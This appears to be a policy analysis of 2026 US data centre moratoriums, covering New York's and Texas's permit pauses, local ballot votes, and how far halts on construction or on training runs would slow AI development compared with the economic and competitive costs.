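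Demand was rising quickly when the governor signed the order. In May, large projects waiting to connect to the state's grid totalled nearly 12 GW, of which more than 8 GW had joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

New York's legislature wants stricter rules. In June it passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which combines a one-year moratorium on certain permits with new obligations for developers. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the act had not yet reached Governor Hochul on 2 December.

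A threshold of 50 MW makes sense for protecting a grid but is too high for limiting AI. A 49 MW site with a PUE of 1.3 and chips like those at Colossus 2 would hold about 44,000 H100-equivalents. On the assumptions used for Colossus 2, the site could reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 44 days. A lawyer for the company DataBank told the Rockland County Business Journal that its 15 MW expansion was exempt because the whole site would stay below 50 MW. The local planning board still voted unanimously for a deeper environmental review.

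Texas is the largest American market for new data centres, and its pause on them was short. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects waiting to connect to the grid, and on 21 September the state froze environmental permits. Two campaign groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after his order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). Abbott lost his bid for re-election in November, and within two weeks regulators had resumed issuing permits (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January, according to *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (Focal News, 2026).

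Other states are divided. Oregon has frozen air and water-discharge permits until July 2027, and a Virginia senator has proposed a three-year pause (DCD, *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*, and other DCD reports). Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. By July, lawmakers in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict data centres, although most of the restrictions in force were local (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that in most states at least one city or county had moved to pause construction.

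### The votes of 3 November

In April, Port Washington in Wisconsin voted by about two to one to restrict future data centre projects. *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes this as the first vote of its kind. In June, Monterey Park in California banned data centres by 10,321 votes to 1,362.

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local data centre measures on the ballot in ten states on 3 November. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, Illinois, opposed building AI data centres there, as did 74% to 83% of voters in four townships in the south of the state.

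Many of these votes will stop less construction than the headlines suggest. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Mother Jones article that says voters in all the other places either banned data centres or halted every planned one. But the Joliet vote was advisory, so the council may ignore it. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Redbud Consulting, 2026) counts bans, limits on megawatts, zoning decisions and advisory questions together. The places that voted are also not a representative sample of the country, since a town is most likely to hold a vote when someone wants to build a data centre there.

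Opponents of large data centres give mostly local reasons. The stated aims of Monterey Park's measure were to protect air, drinking water and public health, and to prevent higher electricity and water rates, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises anger over utility costs and pollution. Texans have complained of noise, light and water pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concerns about local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure, the second of which is the closest to a concern about AI itself.

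A national poll published the day after the election found that more than half of midterm voters considered AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. The poll combined the two subjects, so the result could reflect worries about jobs, electricity bills or dangerous models. The November votes are strong evidence that people do not want these sites nearby but weak evidence that they want to slow AI, though many may want both.

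### How much would a pause delay?

Local pauses have delayed few projects so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at about 21 GW of planned capacity in areas with such pauses and expected delays at only three projects, totalling 2.3 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The count left out the Texas pause. Most of the other projects already had their permits or did not need the paused permit until after the pause ended.

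A pause on permits would also come too late to affect a large amount of capacity. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that 40 campuses with a combined capacity of more than 24 GW will open next year. Most are more than half finished, with their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place. The Sanders bill would stop work on any American AI sites among them, whereas a halt that covered only new projects would let them finish.

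Capacity planned for 2028 is more exposed to a pause. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, expect the United States to add 62.2 GW that year, most of it at sites where construction has not begun. Texas accounts for close to 30%, or about 18 GW. Before the election, Hinojosa wanted a pause to last until the legislature gave communities a say, protected household bills and ended tax incentives for data centres. If she imposes one in January, it could end with the legislative session in May or continue until new laws take effect in late summer, so it would last about four to eight months. Some projects could still open on time after such a delay, but a site on a tight schedule to open at the start of 2028 probably could not.

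SemiAnalysis has customers in the industry, and its forecasts are ambitious. Opening dates for large sites have tended to slip even without moratoriums. If fewer sites open than the firm expects, it will be hard to tell how much of the shortfall came from pauses and how much from shortages of power, workers or money.

Barkin and colleagues also examined the positions of 20 candidates. Nine wanted to pause new construction and eleven wanted only to set conditions on it, with both groups split about evenly between the parties. Conditions worry the firm much less than a pause, because a developer can pay for grid upgrades or change its cooling and then build. Conditions may therefore be enough for a resident worried about bills or water, if officials enforce them, but they do little for someone who thinks the country already has too much computing power.

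### Would a halt make AI safer?

The safety case for a halt is that without new data centres, the supply of compute would stop growing, AI progress would slow, and governments and researchers would have more time to prepare. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the bill as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity.

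ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, opposes banning data centres in a single country. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation*, Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would pursue superintelligence in other ways, such as improving their algorithms, using the sites they already have or building abroad. As an example of better algorithms, they cite an estimate that the cost of training a model equal to GPT-2, which came out in 2019, has fallen from about $43,000 to $73. The cost fell by a factor of nearly 600 in about seven years, or 2.5 a year, though some of the fall came from better chips.

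By a rough estimate, a halt would slow AI development but not stop it, because algorithms would keep improving. In about 18 months, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest site planned for 2028, should have about four times the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, they will improve by a factor of about 15 over the same period. Together, these gains would make the largest possible training run about 60 times as powerful as today's, in terms of the ability it could produce. With a halt, the increase would be about 15 times.

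A halt lasting several years could still slow AI research substantially, because the search for better algorithms also depends on compute. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, if a developer's research compute stayed level instead of quadrupling, the developer would end up progressing at a little over half the speed it otherwise would. Leahy and Alfour give this effect too little weight.

The early effect would be smaller because the leading developers could rent chips from everyone else. Five of them used about 38% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so they could in theory expand to about 2.6 times that level without new buildings. They would have to outbid startups, universities and other businesses, which would concentrate AI in fewer hands. A halt would therefore probably affect those with the least money for chips first and the most capable models later.

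### Building abroad and competing with China

Leahy and Alfour also object that a domestic ban would be "unilateral disarmament", because AI already helps armies, scientists and software companies, and a US ban would give China no reason to stop. They prefer an international agreement that takes effect only after enough countries have joined, with mutual inspections and penalties such as export controls or sanctions for countries that break it.

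The Sanders bill partly addresses the risk that companies would build data centres abroad instead. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, currently nearly everywhere. An American company could still lease a site in the Gulf, but it could not legally send American chips there. To work, the ban would have to cover chips that factories in Taiwan ship directly to other countries, and officials would have to stop smuggling, which existing controls on sales to China have not done.

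Moving abroad has its own risks. NYU Stern's *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* connects opposition in the United States with the Iranian attacks on data centres in the Gulf. After the strikes on Amazon, Iran also claimed to have damaged an Oracle site in the United Arab Emirates, which the Emirates denied. Companies that cannot build at home may still accept that danger, but it makes the Gulf a less attractive alternative than it was a year ago.

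China would not catch up immediately. Even if Chinese companies tripled their computing capacity every year, they would need about 2.4 years to get from 5% of today's world total to the 71% that five American companies own. Huawei's limited chip production would probably slow them further. A pause of a few months would therefore reduce the United States' lead in hardware only slightly, but an open-ended pause could eliminate it. The lead in models might disappear sooner, because Chinese developers can copy published methods and use their chips more efficiently.

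### The case for building

Those who want to keep building often appeal to national security, as the Justice Department did in the lawsuit over the Southaven turbines. This is a better argument against shutting down an existing site than against pausing new ones. A halt on construction would leave existing data centres running, so the armed forces could keep using the models they have. They would lose some future improvement, which matters mainly if a rival keeps building.

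The economic argument is stronger. About three quarters of the 33.8 GW due in the 20 busiest states in 2027 is already under construction. If all of that were for AI, stopping it would cost the owners around $250 billion to $300 billion a year in revenue, based on Cleanview's figure of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt. The loss would be lower if that figure is too high, or if the remaining sites could charge more. Builders, equipment makers and customers who want the computing power would also lose out.

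Much less of that money reaches the places where the data centres are built. Construction employs many people for a few years, but SpaceXAI's six planned data centres in Southaven are supposed to create only 100 jobs. Local taxes can be worth more than the jobs, unless the state has waived them to attract the company. A Texas senator has filed a bill to repeal the state's sales tax exemptions for data centres. Developers elsewhere have begun offering credits towards household electricity bills, and Amazon and Google have started to drop the secrecy agreements they used to ask local officials to sign. Opposition has therefore already won residents some benefits without a national halt.

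Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that moratoriums work only if officials use the time to gather data, make companies more open and bring residents, lawmakers and the industry together. New York's order at least requires a study. Abbott's pause ended before anyone had published the full findings of the audit it was supposed to wait for.

### Stopping construction or stopping training

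A developer can also slow down by delaying a training run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

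In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay. Its median estimate is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7% of the six weeks. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas in the meantime and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate covers only lost time, so the delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make its models much harder to steal or misuse.

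A six-week halt on new construction would probably do even less, since a data centre takes 18 to 30 months to build. The measures differ most in how soon they would affect the development of frontier models and who could enforce them.

| Measure | What it would slow | How soon | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local bans | New sites in one place | About two years, if companies do not build elsewhere | Planning officials and courts |
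| New York's order | New sites of 50 MW or more in the state | About two years | State permit office |
| Sanders bill | All construction and upgrades of AI sites in the country | Within months | Energy Department, with inspections and subpoenas |
| Anthropic's delay | One company's next pretraining run | At once | Anthropic |
| International ban on superintelligence | Development in every member country | After enough countries join | Governments, with checks that could take years to prepare |

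The Sanders bill would be the easiest of the broad measures to check, because satellites and utilities would reveal a new gigawatt site long before it opened. But the bill sets no fine for breaking the halt. The energy secretary could make future permits depend on compliance, but that would not deter a company with no plans to build more. Inspectors would also have to visit existing sites to catch owners who replaced old chips with new ones.

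Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm that it has stopped pretraining, and no other company has to follow its example. A government could order every domestic developer to stop large training runs and require cloud companies to report violations. This ban would affect dangerous models much sooner than a halt on construction would, and data centres could keep serving their users. Extending the ban to rival countries would require inspecting what their chips are doing, and the methods for that are not ready.

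If governments halted large training runs but let construction continue, developers could rush ahead when the halt ended. If a developer's computing capacity tripled during a one-year halt, it could then finish in about 33 days a run that would previously have taken 100, and it could also use a year's worth of algorithmic improvements. Limiting construction at the same time would prevent some of that rush. This is a better safety argument for pausing data centres than the hope that a pause alone would stop dangerous AI.
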